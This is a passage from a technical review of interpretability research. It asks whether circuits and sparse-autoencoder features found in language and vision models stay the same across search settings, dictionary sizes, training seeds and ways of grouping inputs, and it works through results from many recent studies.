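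Mahale's result is stronger as evidence about the methods. About 48% of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% mainly in late layers. Even among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs differed in which layers mattered most. The combination of ablation type and contrasting prompts accounted for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size. A single circuit from this range therefore gives some information about GPT-2 small, but it also depends a good deal on the settings used to find it.

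Makou and colleagues have direct evidence that searches are unstable and that several small subgraphs can do the same job. Their results are also consistent with the model having several independent routes, but they say that showing this would require targeted ablation of multiple circuits.

### Testing every subset of a neuron group

Searches can miss alternative circuits, so Yavuz used groups of neurons small enough to test exhaustively. The interpretability company Goodfire had changed Qwen3-32B's answer to a *Lion King* riddle from "Scar" to "Simba" by removing 18 neurons. Yavuz asked how many neurons must be removed to cause such a change and whether removing different neurons could also cause it.

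The experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer on 28 of 32 questions, counting each model separately, while replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

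Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. Across all questions, the smallest such subset had between one and eight neurons. Subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer on three of ten questions in Qwen, seven of ten in Llama and seven of eight in Gemma.

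These results show that more than one group of neurons can often change the answer, but they don't show that the groups are redundant. Redundant groups can each produce the right answer without the other. Interfering with either group can also disrupt the answer when the network needs both, just as one failed bulb darkens a whole string of old Christmas lights.

The number of alternatives also depends on how confident the model was. When the right answer led by less than 4 logits, 13 of 15 questions had separate subsets of neurons that could each change the answer. When the lead was larger, only 4 of 13 did, and on the other nine, any two subsets that changed the answer shared at least one neuron. Yavuz chose the 4-logit cut-off after seeing some of the data, but the pattern makes sense because a small lead takes fewer neurons to overturn.

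## Whether a learned feature keeps its identity across inputs and training runs

Every search described so far started from a behaviour that somebody chose. Researchers usually find features without choosing a behaviour first, so features are a good test of the realist view that a network's parts have boundaries of their own. If that view is right, researchers should find much the same features when they allow for a longer list or retrain the feature-finding method from a different random start.

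### A dictionary built without a task

Most features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rebuilds a network's activations from a few entries, or latents, of a long dictionary. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, an SAE takes an activation vector x and computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

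The first line is the encoder. It produces a list f with one strength for each latent, and the function σ turns most of these strengths into zero. The second line is the decoder. Each latent has its own direction, a column of W_dec, and the decoder adds up the directions in proportion to the strengths. The result, x̂, should be close to x. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

where the first term is the reconstruction error, S(f) is a sparsity penalty such as the sum of the strengths, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. A common variant, the TopK SAE, has no penalty and simply keeps the k strongest latents on each input.

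Suppose three latents have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and x is (1.2, 1.6). The first two can together rebuild x with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, which add up to 2.8. The third can rebuild it alone with a strength of 2. Both reconstructions are exact, but training favours the third latent because it incurs a smaller penalty on total strength.

None of this requires a contrasting prompt, a score for the output or a label for the behaviour, but researchers still choose the text, the layer, the number of latents and the level of sparsity.

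A latent's direction doesn't change after training, so it is natural to count the latent as the same feature on every input. This identifies the feature by its vehicle (what does the representing), a term Williams and colleagues borrow from the philosophy of mind. Its content (what it represents) could still differ from one input to the next.

### The same latent on different inputs

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) describes a latent whose content does differ across inputs. It comes from a dictionary of 4,096 latents for gemini-embedding-2, a model that turns a whole text into one vector. The latent fires on a list of mathematical transforms, a description of an electrical transformer, and a question about whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons (two sides in the *Transformers* films). In a dictionary of 131,072 latents for the same model, the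 Autobots question mainly activates a separate latent for the film franchise. The smaller dictionary has one direction for several topics that share little besides a word.

A latent can also fail to fire when its label applies. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) gave Gemma-2-2B spelling prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and examined an SAE for one of its early layers. Latent 6510 seems to detect words that start with S, but it doesn't fire on "short". Latent 1085 fires instead, and it responds only to variants of that word.

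The model can still spell "short", so its activations must contain information about the word's first letter. To find it, Chanin and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that picks out the direction for "starts with S". They compared this direction with each latent's by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Latent 1085 scores only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's score, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating it reduced the model's preference for S far more than ablating any other latent did. After they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect.

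Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and the sparsity penalty explains it. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are directions at right angles, each present with a strength of 1. Separate latents for them would need a total strength of 2. A single latent that points halfway between them can represent both with a strength of 1.41, provided that the "starts with S" latent stays off. In a simulation with four features, an SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing whenever both were present. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested. In an example from *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, a latent fires on 95% of the words that begin with S and misses the other 5% for no apparent reason.

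### Dictionaries of different sizes

When researchers train a larger dictionary, several narrow latents often replace one broad latent, an effect called feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, that split into three latents for letters, digits and encoded text. Some splits are harmless, such as the one Chanin and colleagues found between uppercase and lowercase L, where both latents are easy to recognise. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a more awkward case, in which a punctuation latent splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. Methods that decompose a network's weights are meant to avoid splitting.

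Feature splitting would be a minor problem if SAEs of every size contained the same features at different levels of detail. Leask and colleagues tested whether they do by stitching, or moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They classed a latent as novel if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller SAE. Adding novel latents usually reduced the error, while adding the others usually increased it because the SAE then represented the same information twice. They therefore swapped those other latents for their counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of adding them.

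The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 that were novel compared with the SAE half its size. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller SAE have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent is active, the smaller SAE's error exceeds the larger one's by 0.77, compared with 0.48 on other inputs. The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete. The number of latents counted as novel depends on the similarity cut-off, which was 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma.

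Another problem is that in larger dictionaries, one latent can represent a combination of features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine latents can instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one needs to be active. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

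They conclude that the latents are not atomic. A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, so the parts carry meaning. However, the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the directions, and its dictionary size was also a choice. The result shows that someone can break "Einstein" into meaningful parts, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 does so.

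Peng and colleagues are more hopeful about finding basic units. They assume that a network builds each activation from a small number of atomic features, and prove that under certain conditions only one such set of features describes the activations efficiently. Their theory predicts that a small dictionary contains the most common atomic features and that every larger dictionary contains them too. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary.

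The theory also predicts that broad features lost to splitting should come back. Peng and colleagues followed the latent that best detects text starting with the letter "a", and measured how often it fires on particular two-letter beginnings:

| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The broad latent breaks up at a dictionary size of 2,048 and is whole again at 131,072. Letting more latents be active at once in the smaller dictionaries removed the break-up, so too much sparsity seems to be the main cause.

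These findings only partly conflict with Leask and colleagues'. Both teams found that larger dictionaries add new latents, but they disagree about latents like "Einstein". According to Peng and colleagues, these are mixtures that a large enough dictionary with the right sparsity would separate. That is plausible for the letter "a", but the evidence comes from models that produce one vector per text, and nobody knows the right sparsity for a language model in advance. About 30% of the directions also failed to persist.

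### A second training run

Changing only the seed is a stricter test, because the network, the text and the size of the dictionary all stay the same. Latents have no natural order, so researchers first have to pair them up. Suppose one SAE has latents A1 and A2, the other has B1 and B2, and their directions have these cosine similarities:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| A2 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

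Matching each A latent to its nearest neighbour pairs both with B1, and both pass a cut-off of 0.7. If the pairs have to be one-to-one, the highest total similarity comes from pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2. A2 then has a similarity of 0.60, which is below the cut-off, so it counts as an orphan. For real dictionaries, the two procedures give nearly the same results.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) pairs latents one-to-one and counts a latent as shared if the encoder and the decoder both pair it with the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this strict definition, two SAEs with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. Two smaller SAEs for Pythia 160M shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine of these smaller SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each had no partner in any of the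 others.

Many orphans, the latents with no close match in the other SAE, have clear descriptions. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description accurately predicts when it fires. The latent it is paired with in the other SAE has a similarity to it of 0.10 and fires on fragments of words. A clear description is therefore weak evidence that a latent would appear again in another training run.

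Good reconstruction isn't much evidence that two SAEs have learned the same features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of text with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference, but for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents had a strict match. With 50 million tokens, that share rose to 29%.

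Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and chose one as the reference. For each of its latents, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a similar direction. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

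Published figures for stability differ a good deal, partly because they measure different things. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, got very different results from the same network by changing k, the number of latents active at once:

| Study | Network and dictionary | What counts as the same latent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
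| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 latents | Encoder and decoder match in one other run | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, 32,768 latents | Encoder and decoder match in one other run | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 latents, k = 64 | Decoder matches in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 latents, k = 64 | Decoder matches in both of two other runs | 64% |
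| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 latents, k = 256 | Decoder matches in both of two other runs | 3% |

In the last row, only 21% of the latents fired often enough to count as live, and about 16% of those were stable. Stability also depends on the type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of latents were stable in an SAE with a simple sparsity penalty, although it reconstructed the activations less accurately than the TopK version.

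Stable latents contribute much more to the reconstruction than unstable ones. Because unstable latents fire less often, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable one in the comparison. Removing the unstable latents still damaged the reconstruction much less than removing the stable ones. It also harmed GPT-2's predictions much less when they put the damaged reconstruction back into the model. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents more often mention substrings, capital letters and punctuation, while those of stable latents more often mention phrases and broader meanings.

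They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. These SAEs produced few stable latents, but many of their latents still received convincing descriptions. Stability, unlike convincing descriptions, therefore distinguishes the trained network from the random one. This gives some support to the view that the stable half of the dictionary represents real features of the network.

### Different latents in the same subspace

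A latent may be unstable because training runs find the same subspace of the activation space but divide it into different directions. Suppose one SAE covers a three-dimensional subspace with latents along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a second covers it with latents along (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. The highest cosine similarity between a latent in one SAE and a latent in the other is 0.67, so a cut-off of 0.7 would count none of them as shared.

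Gerasimov and colleagues found that, in GPT-2, the main directions among one run's unstable latents also accounted well for the unstable latents of other runs. In a simulation with 100 features, they placed 80 freely in a 32-dimensional space and confined the other 20 to a plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, while latents from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

The simulation shows that this mechanism is enough to make latents unstable, but not how much of the instability in GPT-2 it explains. The unstable latents in GPT-2 have an effective rank of about 60% of the space's dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. A region as large as the one the unstable latents occupy is more likely to be found twice by chance than a smaller one.

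### The same direction with a different effect

Latents with matching directions could still fire on different inputs, because the encoder determines when a latent fires and the decoder determines what it adds. Lim and colleagues found that matched stable latents in Pythia-70M fired on nearly the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had correlations close to zero.

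Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, went on to test their effects, though in vision models. Li ablated a latent, separately ablated its match from another seed, and compared the resulting changes in the model's whole output:

error = ‖second change − first change‖² / ‖first change‖²

with both parts summed over many images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. For example, a second change that points the same way as the first but is half as large has an error of exactly 0.25.

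Li used two models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 12% of 2,560 matched pairs passed. The pass rate was 41% in layer 11 of SigLIP and 70% in layer 11 of DINOv2, where the dictionary was smaller. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder similarities both above 0.7 still failed.

Part of the gap comes from the thresholds. At the layer where the latents act, Li shows that the error equals

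1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, ρ measures how closely the two latents' strengths agree across inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Suppose that c is 0.7 and the latents fire in perfect proportion, so ρ is 1. The smallest possible error is then 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, twice the limit. A pair needs a decoder similarity of at least 0.87 to have any chance of passing at that layer, so many pairs that seed studies count as "the same latent" would fail this test however well their firing agreed. A looser limit of 0.5 raises the pass rate in layer 6 only to 16%, though, so the strict limit isn't the main problem there.

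Feature splitting doesn't explain most of the failures either. When Li replaced the single match with a weighted sum of all the second SAE's latents, the number of pairs that passed in layer 6 rose only from 304 to 345.

### Four criteria that can disagree

Researchers can thus call two latents the same because they have the same direction, fire on the same inputs, have the same causal effect, or lie in the same subspace. These criteria give different answers in several of the reported cases:

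| Latents compared | Direction | Triggering inputs | Causal effect | Subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li's copies of an SAE with the encoders shuffled | Same | Different | Different | Same |
| One matched pair in layer 11 of DINOv2 | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | Different | Nearly the same |
| Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable latents | Different | Not compared | Not compared | Largely the same |
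| Latents 6510 and 1085 in Gemma-2-2B | Different | Different | Both carry "starts with S" | Not compared |

The shuffled copies give the clearest evidence that latents can share a direction but differ in effect. Li kept every decoder direction but gave each latent another latent's encoder. Each pair therefore had a decoder similarity of exactly 1, yet all 640 pairs failed the test of effects.

In the DINOv2 pair, the two latents add nearly the same thing at their own layer, with an error of 0.178. By the formula, their directions and firing must each agree to at least 0.91. But their ablations differ by 0.451 at the output, and this difference persisted on new images, so later layers can evidently magnify a small disagreement. Such cases are rare, since agreement at the layer predicted the result at the output for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. At least in these vision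 models, direction is a good guide to effect only when combined with firing.

Comparing the inputs that trigger two features requires choosing a sample of text or images, and comparing their effects requires choosing which output to measure. Li measured the whole output, so the comparison involved no task. Chanin and colleagues measured the logit for the right letter minus the average logit for the wrong letters, which scores performance on a task. So even when a method finds latents without a task description, deciding whether two of them are the same may require one.

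The subspace criterion is the loosest, and sometimes it is too loose. If a network stores all first names in one subspace, the criterion doesn't distinguish the feature for "Mary" from the feature for "John".

### Making latents more repeatable

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried to remove the instability by penalizing large weights during SAE training. In SAEs for Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that met Paulo and Belrose's strict definition across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

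The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the penalty also left most of the latents inactive. At one level of sparsity, 1,699 latents remained active, compared with 16,384 in the ordinary SAE. Those percentages therefore amount to about 600 shared latents with the penalty and at most about 330 without it. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, but they didn't test an ordinary SAE of that size. The remaining latents were easier to use, however. Among latents with a usable description, adding one to the model's activations changed its text in the expected direction 13.0% of the time, up from 6.3%.

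*Attribution-Guided Distillation* repeatedly retrains an SAE and keeps only the latents that contribute most to the model's predictions. Jedryszek and Crook report that this leaves a core of 197 latents out of about 65,000. But each round freezes the encoder directions of the latents it keeps, so their survival is weaker evidence that features keep their identity across training runs than a match between two independent runs would be.

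Gerasimov and colleagues collected latents from many training runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear across runs. After brief further training, the dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary sparse autoencoder. This training also made some latents less stable, which suggests that unstable directions can help with reconstruction.

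If a method returned the same dictionary on every training run, researchers would have a single set of latents to report, but that wouldn't by itself show that those latents are the network's own units, because a strong enough constraint can make any method repeatable.

### Subspaces that act like variables

Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, start with subspaces instead of single directions. They expect a network to use the same subspace for features that never occur together. For example, the previous word in a sentence can't be both "the" and "a", so all its possible values can share a few dimensions without interfering with one another. They expect features that often occur together to be stored in separate subspaces at right angles to each other.

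Their method looks for this arrangement using only activations:

1. Rotate the activation space and cut it into small blocks of dimensions.
2. Within each block, find every activation's nearest neighbour.
3. Adjust the rotation to make these distances smaller.
4. Merge two blocks if they still carry a lot of information about each other, and continue until no such pair is left.

The distances shrink when each block contains one group of mutually exclusive features. In three dimensions, for example, one group might occupy a plane and another the line at right angles to it. If a block is exactly that plane, its activations fall along a few lines and have close neighbours. If a block cuts across both groups, it mixes their values and the points spread out. In a simulation with two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, the method recovered both subspaces almost perfectly.

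Huang and Hahn tested the subspaces in GPT-2 small against two circuits already described by other researchers, one for indirect object identification (IOI) and one for comparing years. They changed one piece of information in the prompt, such as the previous word or the position of the repeated name, and patched one subspace at a time. If a subspace holds that information, patching it should produce most of the effect. They measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every subspace has the same effect and near 1 when one accounts for nearly all of the effect. The average was 0.71 for their subspaces, 0.56 for subspaces made from groups of SAE latents, and 0.21 for random ones.

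The advantage depends partly on the measure used. The averages include versions of the measure that adjust for the size and variance of each subspace. Without those adjustments, the groups of SAE latents did better on two of the five tests, both about the repeated name in layer 8.

Treating features as subspaces might also explain why, in the IOI circuits that Li and Subramani built from latents, the latents that select the name vary from example to example. If each feature is a direction, a prompt about Mary and a prompt about John use different features, but they could use the same circuit if both names are values of one variable in one subspace. Huang and Hahn's results make this plausible, but they could check their subspaces against circuits only because other researchers had already described those circuits, starting from a task.

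## Grouping inputs by how the network processes them

Huang and Hahn's method finds subspaces without a task, but it doesn't determine which inputs the network processes in the same way. With a task description, the researcher decides this in advance, for example by writing a set of prompts about Mary and John and treating them all as one kind. Without one, researchers can run the network on many different inputs, record how it processes each one, and group the inputs with similar records.

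### Clustering tokens by gradient

Michaud and colleagues made an early attempt to group inputs by how the network processes them in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They conjectured that a language model's abilities consist of many separate skills, which they called quanta, and that larger models perform better because they learn more of them. To find the quanta, they needed to know which predictions rely on the same skill.

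Their method uses the gradient of the model's error on a token, which gives, for every weight, how much a small change in that weight would change the error. If two predictions depend on the same part of the network, their gradients should be large for the same weights. The method has four steps:

1. Collect 10,000 tokens that the model predicts confidently and correctly.
2. Compute the gradient for each token and scale it to length 1.
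3. For every pair of tokens, compute the cosine similarity C of their gradients and convert it to 1 − arccos(C)/π.
4. Apply spectral clustering, which divides the tokens into a chosen number of groups so that similarity is high within each group.

Suppose a network has three weights, and three tokens have the gradients (3, 4, 0), (4, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 5). The first two gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.96, which converts to 0.91. The third is at right angles to both, so its cosine similarity with each is 0, which converts to 0.5. The first two tokens therefore belong together.

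Michaud and colleagues applied this to the smallest Pythia model and asked for 400 clusters. Many of the clusters made sense. In one, the model continues a numerical sequence, and the right answers are different numbers. Most clusters contain predictions of a single token, usually for a recognisable reason. These clusters are weaker evidence of shared mechanisms because the gradient depends on which token is right, so two predictions of the same token are likely to have similar gradients for some weights even if the network reaches them in different ways.

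Another weakness is that the method puts each token in exactly one cluster, as if every prediction relied on one skill. Michaud and colleagues call this assumption unlikely. A fourth token with the gradient (3, 4, 5) would be equally similar to the first and third tokens above, at 0.71, but could join only one cluster. The researchers also had no prior reason to choose 400 clusters. Their theory predicts that cluster sizes should fall from largest to smallest with an exponent of −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result fits the theory but isn't a strict test of it.

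### A circuit for every cluster

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, extended this approach to circuits. They took the tokens in ordinary text that Pythia-70M predicted confidently and correctly, and clustered them using gradients, activations, or estimates of how much each neuron or sparse autoencoder latent affected the right answer. For each cluster, they looked for the latents and connections that contributed most to the probability of the right token, using zeros in place of activations from a contrasting prompt. This produced thousands of circuits without anyone having to write a prompt or name a behaviour.

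Marks and colleagues still made some decisions about what counted as interesting. They left out any token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the same passage, because Pythia-70M is very good at copying from earlier text and copying could otherwise have taken up many of the clusters.

Close examination of two clusters showed that each combined more than one mechanism. In one, the model predicts the word "to" before a verb, but the inputs seem to need different mechanisms. Some latents detect words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to". Others detect an object that can come before "to", as in "They asked us to". The two mechanisms stay partly separate until the last layer.

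The other cluster is about continuing sequences such as "Step 1, Step 2, Step 3". Some latents increase many kinds of numbers and letters by one, while others detect a particular repeated pattern, such as a word followed by "3". These two mechanisms can work together on a single prompt, with one detecting the "3" and the other turning it into a "4". In this case, the inputs don't need to be split just because the circuit contains two mechanisms.

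In a post on the forum LessWrong, David Udell describes a failed attempt to replicate part of this work in GPT-2 small. Udell's team didn't test the clustering. They built circuits of latents for five single prompts and checked whether the circuits explained the model's next word. For each prompt, they looked at the latent with the largest estimated effect:

| Prompt | Model's top word | Words promoted by the top latent |
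|---|---|---|
| "Copyright (C" | ")" (82%) | Closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| "The biggest name in basketball is Michael" | "Jordan" (81%) | Surnames of various Michaels |
| "Make America Great" | "Again" (95%) | Capitalised transition words |
| "To be or not to be, that is the" | "question" (6%) | "question" |
| "Good morning starshine, the Earth says" | "hello" (9%) | Computer code |

Udell counts the first and fourth as successes. Even for those two, the latents further back didn't help explain the prediction. The three strongest influences on each were two latents with no clear meaning and one for casual exclamations, which was the same for both prompts.

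The post attributes the problem to the autoencoders, each of which approximates the model's activations at only one point in the network, and suggests that circuits need features that span several layers. This is plausible, but the team didn't test such a method on the same five prompts. The attribution method may also be partly responsible. Udell's team multiplied each latent's activation by a single gradient. Marks and colleagues had found that this underestimates effects in the earliest layers, so they averaged the gradient over several steps. Five prompts are too few to be conclusive, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a circuit explains a prediction just because its latents have readable labels.

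### Graphs for single prompts

Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced a model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a block's output from its input, so its features can stand in for the block's computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can contribute to the output of several later blocks. The researchers ran this replacement model on one prompt and drew an attribution graph showing which nodes influenced which others. According to PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, the nodes are active features, input tokens, possible next words, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

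The edges are easy to compute. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, give the basic formula for the effect of an earlier feature on a later one:

effect = (earlier feature's activation) × (its decoder direction · the later feature's encoder direction)

The second factor depends only on weights, so it is the same for every prompt. Suppose a feature for Dallas has an activation of 2, and its direction has a dot product of 0.5 with the direction of a feature for Texas. The edge between them has a strength of 1. On a prompt about Miami, the Dallas feature is inactive, so the edge disappears even though no weight has changed.

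The fuller version of the formula includes paths through attention heads, but it treats the heads' attention as fixed. The graph therefore leaves out why a head attended to one word and not another. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace exactly this part of the computation. Their method, ACC++, works backwards from the answer:

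1. Find the components that directly raise the logit of the right answer.
2. For an attention head among them, pick a pair of positions where one attends strongly to the other.
3. Split the matrix that determines the head's attention into separate directions, and measure what each earlier component adds along each direction. Each combination of component and direction is a possible signal.
4. Remove the most important signals one at a time until the attention falls below a threshold. Those signals become edges in the circuit.
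5. Repeat from the components that sent them.

The attention a position receives depends on how its score compares with the scores of the other positions. If a head can attend only to "Mary", with a score of 3, or "store", with a score of 1, "Mary" gets 88% of the attention. Removing a signal that adds 2 to the score for "Mary" alone lowers this to 50%, while removing one that adds 2 to both scores changes nothing. An earlier version of the method did not account for this, and its circuits were two to ten times as large.

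On indirect object identification (IOI), ACC++ found an average of 85 components and 154 signals per prompt in GPT-2 small. It needed one run of the model and no contrasting prompt, although someone still had to choose which answer to trace. The circuits fell into distinct clusters. In GPT-2, the clusters depended mainly on which name came first, while in Pythia-160M they depended on smaller changes in wording. Rai and colleagues' transfer scores partly support this finding for GPT-2. Their circuit for sentences that begin "When Mary and John" scored only 0.52 on sentences that begin "When John and Mary", while the circuit found for the latter scored 0.85 on them. Transfer in the other direction worked well.

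Franco and colleagues also traced IOI in four languages. The same components appeared in each, but the signals between them were often specific to one language. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison reports that Anthropic found similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku. These results don't contradict each other, because the models and methods differ. Even within Franco and colleagues' study, whether two languages share a mechanism depends on whether one compares components or signals.

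Even an accurate graph for one prompt doesn't determine which other prompts use the same mechanism. Suppose one graph leads from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another from Miami to Florida to Tallahassee. They might have no place-name features in common, yet both go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They count as the same circuit only if we compare what the features do rather than the features themselves.

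To compare what features do, someone has to group them. *ADAG* (2026) automates this for a set of prompts about capitals, grouping features into 64 clusters by what influences them and what they influence. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives a language model the 50 most influential features for a prompt and instructs it to group them by meaning, not by grammar or sentence structure. That may make most graphs easier to read, but for a sentence like "The parents are", a group of features that detect plural subjects might be what a reader needs. The instructions therefore still reflect people's ideas about what matters, although no one has named a task.

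Golimblevskaia and colleagues group inputs separately for each feature. They collect 100 texts that activate a feature, list the earlier features and attention heads that contributed to the activation on each text, and cluster the texts by how much these lists overlap. This can separate texts that activate the same feature through different routes, but it doesn't produce groups for the model as a whole.

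### Clustering prompts by their edges

Rai and colleagues propose a method that does produce such groups, called DCD-Cluster (DCD stands for data-driven circuit discovery). It sorts the prompts into groups before averaging their edge scores:

1. Score every edge on each prompt with EAP-IG. This gives each prompt a list of about ten thousand scores in GPT-2 small and about a million in Llama-3.1-8B.
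2. Turn each list into ones and zeros. The strongest edges that together make up 99% of the total score become 1, and the rest become 0. If five edges score 50, 30, 15, 4.5 and 0.5, the first four become 1.
3. Reduce each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the lists vary most.
4. Cluster the prompts with k-means. This assigns each prompt to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its prompts, and repeats.
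5. Find a separate circuit for each cluster.

The number of clusters, K, is chosen using the gap statistic, which compares how tight the clusters are with how tight they would be in evenly scattered data.

They first gave the method unlabeled prompts from several tasks. It found seven clusters in GPT-2 small, seven in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and eleven in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and each cluster contained prompts from only one task. The circuits for GPT-2's IOI clusters did well on IOI and badly on sequence completion, while the other clusters' circuits did the reverse. Random groups of prompts of the same sizes produced circuits that worked on both tasks, much like the merged circuits in their earlier experiment.

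This is less impressive than it seems, because the task labels had already affected the edge scores. EAP-IG needs a contrasting prompt, and Rai and colleagues made these differently for each task, replacing a name for IOI and using a different sum for addition. In the earlier example with five edges, two contrasts for the same sentence gave different circuits. If half of a dataset used one contrast and half used the other, DCD-Cluster could split it into two clusters even though the network processed every sentence the same way. The tasks here differ enough that they would probably separate anyway, but a test without task-specific contrasts would be more convincing.

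DCD-Cluster can separate variants of a single task if someone already knows how many there are. Rai and colleagues had found seven pairs of variants in which neither variant's circuit worked on the other. When they set K to the number of variants, DCD-Cluster kept the two variants apart in all seven pairs. For IOI, every prompt went into a cluster dominated by its own variant. For the boxes, 87% to 99% of prompts did, compared with the 50% expected from random assignment. But when the gap statistic chose K for tasks with two or three variants, it typically returned ten clusters.

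The clusters' circuits were less distinct than the clusters themselves. The circuits had clearly different strengths on the two variants in four of the seven pairs, compared with two pairs for circuits from random splits. For the other 129 pairs, where at least one circuit transferred, DCD-Cluster wasn't consistently better than random splits.

The method also finds divisions that may not matter. In GPT-2 small, it put most of the easiest sequence-completion prompts into their own cluster, although the circuit for each variant also works on the others. The contrast may also explain this split, because Rai and colleagues changed different parts of the sequence in the easiest prompts. But it can't fully explain it, since Qwen's clusters mixed all the variants in similar proportions. Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses to test, which seems right, because a cluster alone isn't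 enough to conclude that there is a separate mechanism.

### Several answers to one question

All these methods group inputs, but a model can also give different answers to the same input. In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) group the answers. They sampled 500 different answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions. They described each answer with an embedding, which is a vector that represents the answer's meaning, and with a list of how strongly each transcoder feature in the question contributed to the answer's words.

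They then look for the clusters that minimise

H + β × [γ × (spread in meaning) + (1 − γ) × (spread in mechanism)]

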